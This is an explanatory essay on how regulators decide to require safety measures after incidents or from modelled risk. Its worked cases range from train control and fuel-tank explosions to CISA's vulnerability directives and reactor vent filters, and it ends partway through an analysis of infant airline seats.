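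The NRC can order a change without the usual analysis if a plant does not comply with its existing obligations, or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. It must still document its reasons, but it does not consider cost when adequate protection is at stake. An incident can matter more here than a calculation. A failed valve or a corroded pipe may show that a plant never had the protection on which its licence was based, and the NRC can then order a repair without estimating how many meltdowns it would prevent. No single number defines adequate protection, so the NRC must judge whether a safeguard is necessary for it, and that judgment can determine whether cost is considered.

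### Precaution in Europe

European Union law lets authorities act on weaker evidence under the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures while scientists are still unsure whether a risk is real or how serious it is. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers were adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make livestock grow faster. The EU's governments banned this use because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, which would stop related human medicines from working. The EU's scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk to public health.

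The Court of First Instance, then the EU's second-highest court, upheld the ban. It held that authorities may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. They must first assess the risk scientifically, as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. If they depart from their scientists' advice, as they did here, they need reasons of comparable scientific weight. The measure must also be proportionate.

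Under Pfizer, regulators need neither a count of injuries nor a probability of harm above one half. On a literal reading of Benzene, OSHA could not regulate a chemical with a 20% chance of killing one worker in 100. Under Pfizer, that chemical would probably qualify if the 20% rested on real studies. It is hard to decide when a risk stops being hypothetical. One well-investigated incident can settle the question, but a modelled risk without an incident needs other support, such as an experiment showing that one of the modelled steps actually happens.

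### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, regulators often don't have to justify each safeguard in advance. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty that engineers usually call ALARP. The meaning of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported underground road gave way. The court held that a mine owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out the safeguard only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

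This lowers the annual probability of loss above which the employer must adopt a safeguard. If costs become grossly disproportionate at $k$ times the benefit, that threshold is the break-even probability divided by $k$. The safeguard in the earlier example, costing $100 million a year, broke even at 0.4%. The employer would have to adopt it above 0.13% if $k$ were 3, and above 0.04% if $k$ were 10. British law does not fix a value for $k$, although safety regulators expect it to be larger when the risk is greater.

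Most employers never do this calculation. They follow recognised good practice, such as fitting guards to saws and rails to scaffolding, and much of that practice developed in response to accidents. Calculations matter more for chemical plants and reactors, though Miller would do without them even there.

Under Britain's 1974 Act, a prosecuted employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An employer who cannot estimate a risk may find it hard to prove that another safeguard would have cost too much. In the United States, courts may strike down a rule if the agency cannot estimate the risk, as happened with the CPSC's rule on foam insulation.

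## When have repeated incidents led to a requirement, and when have they not?

In 2008 Congress required American railroads to install positive train control, an automatic braking system. But the agency that regulates rail safety had reported in 1994 and 2004 that preventing the accidents the system could stop would not justify its cost.

### Automatic train brakes

The United States had once required simpler equipment of this kind. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railway safety, ordered railroads to equip a significant part of the network with devices that could warn a crew or stop a train. The devices were expensive, and when passenger traffic shrank after the Second World War, the commission let railroads stop using many of them, and collisions continued.

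In August 1969 two commuter trains met head-on near Darien, Connecticut, and four people died. In response, the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration in 1970 to study whether it could require automatic control of trains. Over the next two decades the NTSB investigated many accidents that began with human error. After a collision in 1986 that injured 153 people, it recommended a binding standard. In 1990 it put the idea on its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements, and the idea stayed on the list for 18 years.

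The rail regulator agreed that the system would prevent accidents but did not think it was worth the money. It spent about $40 million on prototypes and wrote rules to help railroads that chose to install the system. Its 2004 study set off a dispute about the wider public benefits, but nobody submitted data to contradict its finding that the safety benefits were small compared with the cost. The regulator made one exception in 1998, when it ordered every operator between New Haven and Boston to equip its locomotives because Amtrak planned to run trains there at up to 150 miles per hour.

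On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles apparently passed a stop signal and ran head-on into a freight train. The collision killed 25 people and seriously injured more than 130. Less than five weeks later, the president signed a law requiring positive train control.

Congress was already working on the bill before the crash. It had entered the House in May 2007, and both chambers had passed versions of it by 1 August 2008, six weeks before Chatsworth. They still had to agree on one text, and nobody can know whether they would have done so without the crash. An earlier accident also influenced the law. In January 2005 a wrongly set switch at Graniteville, South Carolina, sent a freight train into a parked one, and a tank car released about 60 tons of chlorine. Nine people died, and about 5,400 had to leave their homes for almost two weeks. The law's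 scope fits both accidents, since it covers passenger lines and the busier freight lines on which the largest railroads carry chemicals that are poisonous to inhale.

GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) gives the regulator's estimates for the rule that put the law into effect. Over 20 years, the system would cost about 20 times as much as its benefits were worth. At a 3% annual discount rate, the cost was $13.2 billion and the benefits were $674 million. At 7%, they were $9.5 billion and $440 million.

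Chatsworth hardly changes that ratio. If each death prevented is worth $10 million (a round number chosen for the example), the 25 deaths come to $250 million. Counting deaths alone, the system would have to prevent about 53 such collisions in 20 years, or more than two a year, to cover a cost of $13.2 billion.

Congress told railroads to finish by the end of 2015, and the Federal Railroad Administration called the law's dates "very aggressive". The regulator amended its rule in 2012, and GAO lists the amendment's benefits as savings, including on trackside equipment.

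Once the system is working everywhere the law requires, a few years of records should show whether it prevents ordinary accidents. The 154 preventable accidents on the NTSB's list average about three a year. If accidents would otherwise have continued at that rate, the chance of three years without one would be about 1 in 10,000. Collisions as deadly as Chatsworth are too rare to test this way.

### Exploding fuel tanks

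TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after leaving New York for Paris in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The aircraft had flown about 93,303 hours, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-100*. By the rule of three, that many hours without an explosion could show only that the rate was below about one per 31,000 flight hours, which would still be too high for any airline to survive.

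The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the tank between TWA 800's wings had ignited, but could not determine with certainty what had ignited it. Flight tests and laboratory research showed that the vapour had been between 101 and 127°F at the time of the accident, that it could have ignited at 96°F, and that such an explosion could break up the aircraft. The NTSB also listed two explosions in tanks of this kind from the seven years before the accident: on an Avianca Boeing 727 in November 1989 and a Philippine Airlines 737 in May 1990.

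An explosion needs both a spark and vapour that will burn. The FAA dealt with the spark first, when its *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review* (2001) required manufacturers to show that their designs left no source of ignition inside the tanks. The NTSB wanted airlines to deal with the vapour as well, by replacing some of the oxygen in the tank with an inert gas such as nitrogen. This recommendation was on its Most Wanted list from 2002, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety*. The case for a second safeguard was good because investigators had never identified the spark that destroyed TWA 800, so nobody could be sure that the first rule had removed it.

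The second rule came in July 2008, twelve years after the accident. It required all new aircraft to have, within two years, technology that makes the tank less flammable, and it required airlines to fit this technology to passenger aircraft built after 1991, according to AviationPros' *New Rule Reduces Risk of Fuel Tank Flammability on Passenger Jets* (2008). In *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), the FAA expected the rule and other required measures together to "greatly reduce" the chances of a catastrophic explosion.

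GAO reported that the FAA compared the costs and benefits of eight alternatives and expected the rule to cost $136.1 million or more in any one year. The FAA concluded that the benefits justified the costs. According to GAO's summary, the FAA also noted that the distribution is important when modelling discrete rare events such as these.

An invented example shows how heavily a conclusion like this depends on the assumed effectiveness of the rule against sparks. Suppose three explosions have happened in 300 million flight hours, and the aircraft covered by the rule will fly another 400 million over the next 20 years. With no new safeguard, an analyst would expect four more explosions. If the rule against sparks prevents half of them, two are left for the vapour rule to prevent. If each explosion would cost $1.5 billion in lives and aircraft, preventing those two is worth $3 billion. But if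 the rule against sparks prevents nine tenths, the expected number left is 0.4, and the benefit is only $600 million. The benefit of a vapour rule that costs $1 billion would therefore exceed its cost only under the first assumption. The analyst cannot use the three explosions to choose between the assumptions, because they all happened before the rule against sparks existed.

The count is just as uncertain. Three events are compatible with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8, so even on the more favourable assumption, the benefit could be anywhere from about $600 million to $8.8 billion. If an average of two explosions were left to prevent, there would be a 14% chance that none would have happened without the rule and that airlines would have paid for nothing. With an average of 0.4, the chance would be 67%. Such a rule is something like insurance, so 20 years without an explosion would not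 show that approving it was a mistake.

### Chemical plants

American workplaces that handle dangerous chemicals have had to follow process safety rules since 1992. *Regulatory approaches*, a 2017 paper in an industrial safety journal, lists three disasters that preceded the rules: the gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984, the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, and the explosion at a Phillips 66 plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989. Two of the three happened outside the United States, so American regulators were evidently willing to learn from accidents in places they did not regulate, although they took eight years after Bhopal to do so.

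In August 2012 a fire broke out at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents but cannot impose rules, then proposed a different system, the safety case, which Britain, Norway and Australia use. It requires a company to analyse its hazards in detail and set out what it does about each one. The fire was good evidence that the existing rules had failed to prevent a fire, but it could not show that a safety case would have prevented one.

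*Regulatory approaches* compared major incidents, spills and deaths in the oil and gas industries of the four countries, but the data were incomplete and did not show that either system was superior. In several of the accidents it reviewed, companies had identified the hazards correctly but then made mistakes in running the plant, so a rule requiring a more thorough analysis would not have helped much. Five years after the Richmond fire, the paper still described the 1992 rules as the American approach.

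Repeated accidents are harder to translate into a specific safeguard in chemical plants than on railways. The same device would have prevented every railway accident on the NTSB's list. Chemical plants differ in their materials, equipment and procedures, and the National Academies point out that the most serious risks can arise from interactions particular to one site, which a regulator is unlikely to know about. Accidents with many different causes may be a strong argument for doing something, but they don't identify which safeguard to require. Regulators therefore often require a company to have a system for managing its own risks, which presumes that steady attention to danger makes a disaster less likely.

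### Software that attackers already exploit

One American regulator routinely requires a safeguard after a single incident. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can give federal civilian agencies binding orders on computer security. Since 2015 it has ordered them to fix vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system, and it has changed its grounds for choosing which ones they must fix.

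| Year of directive | Which flaws agencies had to fix | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Those rated "critical" | 30 days |
| 2019 | Those rated "critical" or "high", on systems open to the internet | 15 days for critical, 30 for high |
| 2021 | Those that attackers were known to have used | Usually two weeks, or six months for older flaws |
| 2026 | Ranked by known use and three other factors | 3 to 60 days, or the next major upgrade |

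The first two directives relied on a severity score, which rates how easy a flaw would be to exploit and how much damage could follow. The score is a crude model of risk because it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. It also marked too many flaws as urgent. In 2020 researchers and companies identified 18,358 new flaws, and 10,342 of them, an average of 28 a day, were rated critical or high, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021). Attackers had used only about 4% of all known flaws. The score could also understate the danger of a flaw, because attackers combined several lower-rated flaws to get into a system.

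In November 2021 CISA began publishing a catalogue of flaws that attackers had used. It grew from 290 entries to 787 by July 2022. According to CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 22-01*, 56,342 known flaws were rated critical or high at that point, so an agency that started with the catalogue had a much shorter list. Under the directive, CISA can add a flaw only if it has an official identification number, reliable evidence shows that somebody has exploited it, and there is a clear way to fix it. CISA adds the flaw within 24 hours of learning of the evidence.

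A single attack on a private company can therefore lead to a requirement for all federal civilian agencies, without any count of victims or estimate of benefits. Such a requirement is easier to defend in software than in most other fields because every copy of a program has the same flaw and attackers tend to reuse methods that work. The safeguard is also usually an update that the manufacturer has already written, so if CISA is wrong about a flaw, agencies lose some hours of work rather than the millions a railroad would spend on unnecessary brakes.

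The drawback, as *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) notes, is that the catalogue records exploitation only after it has happened, and may miss targeted attacks that never become public. The delay matters because attackers act quickly. By CISA's figures, 42% of exploited flaws were being used on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

A regulator could try to act earlier by predicting which flaws attackers will use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given flaw in the next month. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared the system's estimates with CISA's catalogue and found that fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws had scored above 50% before CISA listed them. Another 22% had no score until after they were known to be exploited. The paper concluded that the system may not be a reliable predictor.

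The first of these figures is weaker evidence of failure than the missing scores, because even a perfectly accurate system could produce a similar figure. Suppose such a system gives 10,000 flaws a 2% chance of exploitation and 50 flaws an 80% chance. Attackers will use about 200 of the first group and 40 of the second, so only 17% of the exploited flaws will have scored above 50%. The figure does show that an agency that fixes only the flaws with high scores will miss most of the attacks.

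Severity scores have the opposite problem. The same paper looked at 600 flaws that Microsoft had fixed in its monthly updates. Thirteen were in CISA's catalogue, and twelve of those had severity scores above 7 out of 10. An agency that fixed everything above 7 would have dealt with nearly all the flaws that attackers used. But more than half of all new flaws in 2020 also scored above 7, so the agency would have had to fix thousands that attackers never used.

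CISA's latest directive combines incidents with elements of a model. CISA (2026) issued it on 10 June and said that artificial intelligence might further shorten the time between the release of an update and an attack. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or partial control. If all four factors indicate the highest risk, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in. It can leave a low-risk flaw until the next major upgrade.

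ExecutiveGov reported that the new directive replaces those of 2019 and 2021 and that agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt its deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, will make matching rules compulsory for cloud companies by the same date. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The guidance also does not deal with flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them or flaws that have no update, the firm noted, and waiting for an incident does the most harm in those cases.

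The evidence that the catalogue works is encouraging but indirect. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans by Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings, covering more than a million organisations and about a fifth of the catalogue. Organisations resolved half of all detections of listed flaws within 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Federal agencies bound by the directive were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. On average, organisations fixed only 40% of listed flaws on time.

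Neither comparison isolates the effect of the duty. Listed flaws get more publicity, and Edwards found that the speed of repair depended heavily on severity. Federal agencies also differ from schools and small firms in money and staff. Data on how quickly the same agencies fixed similar flaws before 2021 would help. The scans also measure repairs rather than break-ins, and even a faster repair may come after an attack.

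Organisations in general have since become worse at fixing the listed flaws. CyberScoop reported that a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations found they had fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Most of these organisations presumably had no duty to follow the catalogue, so the decline is weak evidence about the directive's effect. The duty was mild even for federal agencies. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the 2021 directive carried no penalty for a missed deadline.

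### Why one accident can move a legislature

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that pushes a neglected problem onto the political agenda. The Chatsworth collision is a good example. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's account of the Senate debate on the final text of the rail bill, five senators mentioned Chatsworth, and one of them also mentioned Graniteville. The Darien collision of 1969 does not appear in that account.

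The accidents on the NTSB's list were spread over 50 years and many states, and most were local news for a few days. When one collision kills 25 people, there are hearings, a national investigation, and relatives who can ask a senator why the train had no automatic brakes. A legislature has time for only a few subjects each year, and a steady toll gives it no particular reason to act this year rather than next. The same can happen in a regulator. The FAA did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX after forecasting more than 15 further crashes, but it grounded the plane three days after a second crash.

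Small incidents can lead to a requirement when an agency already has the power to act and staff whose job is to count them. CISA can list a flaw without waiting for a famous attack, and the small-magnet standard grew out of hundreds of separate injuries to children. Cost also matters. The magnet rule cost millions of dollars a year, and the train brakes cost billions.

The long series of railway accidents also had an effect. By the time Congress took up the bill, the NTSB had spent decades defining what the system should do, the regulator had paid for prototypes, and the four largest freight railroads had settled on the same core technology. Chatsworth gave legislators a reason to finish quickly, but they could do so only because a proposal already existed. After the Richmond fire, by contrast, the Chemical Safety Board wanted to replace a whole system of regulation, and its opponents could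 reasonably ask for evidence that the new one was better.

Disasters probably lead to laws less often than these cases suggest. Bhopal and Chatsworth are well known partly because rules followed them, while disasters that changed nothing are easy to forget. A proper test would count how many of all the accidents above a certain size led to a requirement.

### Do legislatures overreact?

Spending on whatever has just killed people in public leaves less money for other dangers. On the rail regulator's figures, the brakes cost $12.5 billion more than they were worth, which would have saved about 1,250 people if lives could have been saved elsewhere for $10 million each. The Mercatus Center's *Positive Train Control* is a critical review of the regulator's analysis by a research centre that favours free markets. It gave the analysis no points for explaining why the problem was systemic rather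 than anecdotal. It also asked why a rule was needed if some railroads were already installing the system voluntarily, which suggests that they expected it to pay for itself.

A requirement might achieve something that voluntary action could not, because the railroad pays for the brakes but much of the benefit goes to passengers and to people who live beside the track. The system also works best if every railroad's locomotives can use it on every other railroad's lines. The regulator had tried for years to get agreement on common standards, without success, but the companies worked towards compatible equipment as the bill moved through Congress. These reasons do not explain why the requirement was worth $13.2 billion.

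Defenders of regulation after disasters also say that accidents reveal how failures happen. This argument strongly supports the fuel-tank rule. Two tanks had exploded before 1996, but the loss of TWA 800 led investigators to measure how hot the vapour became and how much pressure an explosion could produce. The argument is a poor defence of the train-brake rule, because missed signals were a well-understood cause of collisions long before Chatsworth.

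For the train brakes, the better argument is that the accident overcame resistance. The Federal Railroad Administration wrote that before Graniteville and Chatsworth, the railroads, the NTSB and the regulator itself had generally accepted slow progress because of the cost. But overcoming resistance only helps if the measure is worth having. Supporters could reply that the regulator had undervalued the worst case, such as a large chlorine release in a city. Suppose such an accident would kill 1,000 people, a loss of $10 billion at the same value per life. To close the gap of $12.5 billion over 20 years, the brakes would have to prevent one about every 16 years (and more often once future benefits are discounted). If such accidents were that frequent without the brakes, two or three would have been likely between Darien and Chatsworth, but there were none. The requirement may have been right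 for the riskiest lines, but on these figures it is hard to defend for all the track Congress included.

A legislature that acts in haste can limit the damage by letting the regulator set the scope and deadline. Congress fixed most of the scope and the timetable in the 2008 law, so the rail regulator could reduce the cost only slightly. CISA, by contrast, has replaced or revised its own requirements three times since 2015 without asking Congress for a new law.

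## When has a modelled probability decided whether to require a safeguard?

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show that any failure of its systems that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable". Aviation authorities take this to mean about one such failure in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't test an aircraft for that long, so they calculate the probability and add safeguards until it is low enough.

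The number itself came from an accident count. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The authorities decided that new designs should do no worse, which left one accident per ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed, without claiming any evidence for it, that an airliner has about a hundred different failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

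$\dfrac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$

To meet this limit, manufacturers duplicate equipment, because hardly any single computer or pump fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. If two independent ones each fail once in about 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, they will fail together about 300 times as often. European rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft, whatever that failure's calculated probability.

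The standard is less strict than it sounds. Suppose 4,800 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year. One type of failure occurring exactly at the limit would destroy an airliner about every 70 years, but a hundred types, each at the limit, would together destroy more than one a year. With the same flying hours, the FAA's forecast of 15.4 crashes for the Boeing 737 MAX comes to about 24 per billion flight hours, far above the limit. Boeing had not applied the limit to the fault behind that forecast, because it expected pilots to counter the fault and so did not class it as catastrophic. A numerical standard therefore depends on someone first correctly judging how severe each failure would be.

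### Ships that have to survive a collision

Passenger ships must meet a requirement that is itself a modelled probability. Under the rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, a designer considers each part of the hull that a collision might flood. For part $i$, the designer estimates the probability $p_i$ that the damage is there and the probability $s_i$ that the ship then stays afloat. The sum

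$A = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$

is roughly the chance that the ship survives a collision that opens its hull, and it has to reach a minimum that the IMO sets.

In 2017 the IMO raised the minimum stability required of passenger ships. European studies had first worked out how much extra stability was worth its cost, using formal safety assessment, the IMO's method for judging proposed rules. In this method, analysts list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, propose safeguards, and compare the cost of each safeguard with the deaths it would prevent. They then make a recommendation, and the member governments decide.

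An invented example shows how such a comparison works. Suppose a cruise ship will sail for 30 years and has one hull-opening collision per 1,000 years of service. Raising $A$ from 0.80 to 0.85 makes it 5 percentage points less likely to sink in that collision. If a sinking would kill 1,000 people, the change saves an average of

$0.05 \times 0.03 \times 1{,}000 = 1.5$

lives per ship. If it adds $5 million to the cost of building the ship, each life saved costs about $3.3 million, which many governments would pay. But if the ship would sink slowly enough for all but 200 people to escape, each life costs nearly $17 million. The case for the safeguard can therefore depend as much on the assumed death toll as on the probability of a collision.

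### Reactors that fail to shut down

From about 1969, American reactor engineers argued over whether to require a backup for the control rods. If the rods fail to shut down a reactor in trouble, the core can keep producing far more heat than the plant can remove, and the rising pressure can break the cooling system. The regulator's staff wanted extra equipment for this case. The industry replied that shutdown systems were so reliable that the equipment was not worth buying.

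Most of the dispute was about the probability that the shutdown system would fail when needed, which Lewis and colleagues had estimated at about 6 in 100,000. If 80 reactors each need a sudden shutdown five times a year, that estimate implies one failure about every 40 years. A probability of one in a million would imply one every 2,500 years. Ten years without a failure would be likely in either case, so such a record could not settle the dispute.

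On 25 February 1983, circuit breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to release the control rods after an automatic shutdown signal. The operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. Investigators found that the same breakers had failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed that failure because the operators had started a manual shutdown at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

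If American shutdown systems had responded to 5,000 signals by the time of the Salem failures, the chance of at least one failure would have been about 26% by Lewis and colleagues' estimate, and about 0.5% if the true chance of failure per signal was one in a million. The two failures therefore strongly favoured the higher estimate, though they count as little more than one piece of evidence because the same breakers caused both.

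In 1984 the NRC required owners to install backup equipment that worked independently of the existing shutdown system. Salem had made a shutdown failure hard to dismiss, but it was not the only reason for the rule, because the NRC had already published proposals in 1981. Better maintenance of the breakers would have prevented both failures, so a regulator who knew only about Salem might have required nothing else. The case for an independent backup came from the earlier analysis, which had shown that the rods could fail for many shared reasons. A backup should therefore have as little as possible in common with them.

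### Filters for reactor vents after Fukushima

The tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011 knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Thirty-one American reactors have either Mark I containments, the design used at Fukushima, or Mark II containments. A containment is the strong shell around a reactor, meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. If it loses cooling, steam and hydrogen can build up inside until it fails. Operators can open a vent to lower the pressure, but if the fuel has already melted, radioactive material escapes too, though a filter on the vent would catch much of it.

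The NRC already required plants to filter their releases during normal operation and during the accidents they were designed to handle. In *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the NRC required no filter for the worse accidents in which operators might use these vents.

In November 2012 the NRC's staff advised the commissioners to order filters. Their calculation, in the NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, starts from a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which they based on earlier models of individual plants and their own engineering judgement. Across 31 reactors with an average of 25 years left on their licences, this gives about a 1.5% chance of core damage in at least one reactor.

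The staff then simulated a long power failure and weighted the possible outcomes by their probability. Without new equipment, people within 50 miles of a plant would receive an average of 10.2 person-rem per reactor-year (a person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over a population). A filter would reduce this to 2.0. The NRC valued each person-rem at $2,000. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit of one dollar a year for 25 years is worth

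$\dfrac{1 - e^{-0.03 \times 25}}{0.03} \approx 17.6$

dollars today. The health benefit for one reactor is therefore

$8.2 \times 2{,}000 \times 17.6 \approx 290{,}000$

dollars. The staff added $600,000 for property around the plant, $430,000 for losses at the plant, and $19,000 for radiation doses to workers. The total was about $1.3 million. A filter would cost about $15 million to install and another $1.1 million to maintain, so the benefit was about a twelfth of the cost.

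The staff also tried less favourable assumptions about accidents. The last row below combines their figures for the worst release they considered, in which the plant's other systems catch little of the radioactive material.

| Assumption | Benefit per reactor | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's best estimate | $1.3 million | −$14.8 million |
| Accidents ten times as frequent | $13.4 million | −$2.7 million |
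| Ten times as frequent, with each person-rem worth $4,000 | $16.5 million | +$0.4 million |
| Best-estimate frequency, worst release | about $14.9 million | about −$1.3 million |

The filter fails the test even if the staff underestimated the frequency by a factor of ten, which was roughly the top of their 95% range. Under the other standard assumptions, it would break even only if the frequency were about one in 4,000 per reactor-year instead of one in 50,000. The refusal therefore doesn't depend on a very precise probability, and the size of the loss matters just as much. At the staff's best-estimate frequency, a filter would have to avert about $46 billion of harm per accident to break even, close to the $45 billion that the staff cited for Hurricane Andrew. One of their simulated accidents caused $850 million of damage outside the plant, and the worst release caused $33 billion.

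The price was also uncertain. Some of the people the staff consulted thought a filter would cost $30 million to $45 million, and at that price it would fail in every row of the table.

### Why the staff wanted filters anyway

The staff thought their estimates left out too much. The NRC uses several layers of defence to protect the public, so that a mistake about one need not lead to disaster. The plant should prevent the fuel from melting, the containment should hold in the radioactive material if the fuel melts anyway, and the authorities should evacuate people if the containment fails. The containment worked at Three Mile Island but failed at Fukushima, where evacuation kept radiation doses low but could not protect the land. The staff argued that the frequency and consequences of such accidents were both very uncertain, and that a filter would insure against errors in the earlier layers.

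The staff also listed benefits they could not price. Operators with a filter might open the vent sooner because they would be less afraid of contaminating the countryside, a benefit the staff classed as accident management. Venting also removes hydrogen, which had exploded in the reactor buildings at Fukushima, and one damaged reactor can make it difficult to save others nearby. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* quotes the staff's conclusion that the measurable benefits alone did not exceed the cost, but that a requirement was justified once they also considered the other factors.

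This reasoning could justify any safeguard if staff can add any amount for benefits they cannot measure. To justify this one, those benefits had to be worth about $14.8 million per reactor, eleven times all the benefits the staff could measure. According to the NRC's meeting record, the commissioners asked for a list of past cases in which qualitative factors had justified a change despite an unfavourable calculation.

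The industry's objection was more practical. In NRC's *Briefing on Venting Systems for Mark I and II Containments* (2013), a transcript of a public meeting, Maria Korsnick of the reactor operator Constellation argued that a filter is useless if nobody cools the molten fuel, because the fuel can then breach the containment and radioactive material escapes without passing through the filter. Pumping in water prevents this and also traps radioactive particles inside the containment. She added that leaving a vent open could eventually draw in air and create an explosive mixture, so operators would have to open and close the vent six to eight times in the first day.

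The industry wanted each owner to choose equipment that would achieve a given reduction in releases, with a filter as one option. This approach could save money, but it relied more on pumps and people working during an accident in which other pumps and people had already failed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs a plant very similar to Fukushima, had already set aside space for a filter, but its representative Preston Swafford said at the same meeting that it had not decided whether one was worthwhile.

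### How the commissioners decided

In March 2013 the commissioners declined to order filters. Macfarlane (2013), the NRC's chairman, explained in a letter to Congress that the commissioners had instead ordered stronger vents that would work after the fuel had melted, and had told the staff to develop a rule on filtering. The rule could allow either filters or existing equipment that achieved a similar reduction in releases. The NRC set a deadline of March 2017 for the final rule. *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, reports that the vote was 4–1 against ordering filters, with Macfarlane in favour of them.

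The stronger vents had failed the same cost-benefit test. The staff's best estimate was that they would cost about $2 million per reactor and bring about $780,000 in measurable benefits. The commissioners were willing to order the vents at 2.6 times their calculated benefit, but not the filters at twelve times theirs, so the model did not decide the matter by itself. Uncertainty in the estimates could also explain the vents' smaller gap much more easily. If accidents were ten times as frequent as estimated, the vents would be worth $5.7 million more than they cost, while the filters would still cost more than they were worth.

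Requiring the vents also weakened the case for filters, because the vents would already provide more than half of the benefit that the staff had calculated for a filtered system. Adding the filter would provide about $560,000 more in benefit and cost about $14 million more, or about $25 for each dollar of benefit.

Over the next two years the staff built a more detailed model. The 2012 calculation had used a single general figure for core damage, while the new model had event trees for power failures caused by earthquakes and by faults in the plant, and accounted for the portable pumps and generators that owners had bought since Fukushima. Satorius (2015), the NRC's director of operations, reported in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* that core damage from a long power failure was less likely than the staff had assumed in 2012. The new model also supported the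 industry's point about water, which could prevent molten fuel from breaching the containment in a wide range of accidents. The staff withdrew their advice to require filters and proposed a rule on vents and water instead.

A comparison with the NRC's safety goals counted even more heavily against filters. These goals limit the added risk of death for people who live near a reactor. Even without filters, the risk of fatal cancer was less than a tenth of the limit, and none of the accidents the staff analysed gave anyone a quickly fatal dose. Both risks stayed within the limits even when the analysts assumed that people sheltered in place instead of evacuating. Satorius concluded that filters could not count as a substantial improvement in safety because the risk was already below the goals, which by that reasoning ruled filters out regardless of their cost.

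The case against filters therefore depends on what the NRC decided to count. In the same model, filters reduced the area of land left uninhabitable and the number of people displaced for a long time. But a goal based on deaths gives almost no weight to a family that loses its home and gets out safely. The cost-benefit calculation did count the lost property, but under the backfit rule a favourable result could not justify requiring a safeguard that was not a substantial improvement. The model also left out sabotage and terrorism, for which nobody has a reliable frequency.

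Most countries with reactors of this general kind were requiring filters for most of their plants, according to the international survey that Satorius cited. Their regulators apparently considered a filter's benefit in a severe accident reason enough to require one, while American staff multiplied that benefit by the low probability of such an accident. Enformable's *A Fukushima Lesson Unlearned* (2015), an article by critics of the NRC, pointed out that Japan made filters a condition for restarting reactors. Japanese regulators may have judged the risk of earthquakes and tsunamis to be higher, and they also had to persuade a public that had just lived through the Fukushima accident.

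In August 2015 the commissioners ended work on a rule. They voted 3–1 not to seek public comment on filters, according to the office of Senator Markey (2015), who had pressed for them. Public comment might have produced better evidence on the price of filters or the value of lost land. But given the figures for filters alone, that evidence would have had to change more than one of the staff's assumptions for filters to be worth their cost.

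### Seats for infants on aircraft

American airlines let a child under two travel on an adult's lap without a ticket. Everyone else on board has to wear a seat belt, and an adult cannot hold on to a baby in a crash. After an infant held on a lap died in a 1989 crash at Sioux City, Iowa, the NTSB asked the FAA to require a safety seat for every child. The FAA refused, arguing that parents who had to buy another ticket might drive instead, and that driving is much more dangerous than flying.

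Four numbers decide whether the FAA's argument works. Let $s$ be the number of infants whom the seats would save each year, $N$ the number of trips that infants now make on a lap, $m$ the length of the drive that would replace a flight, and $r$ the number of road deaths per mile. If a fraction $d$ of the families switch to driving, the extra deaths on the road are $dNmr$ a year. The requirement costs more lives than it saves if $d$ is above

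$d^* = \dfrac{s}{Nmr}$

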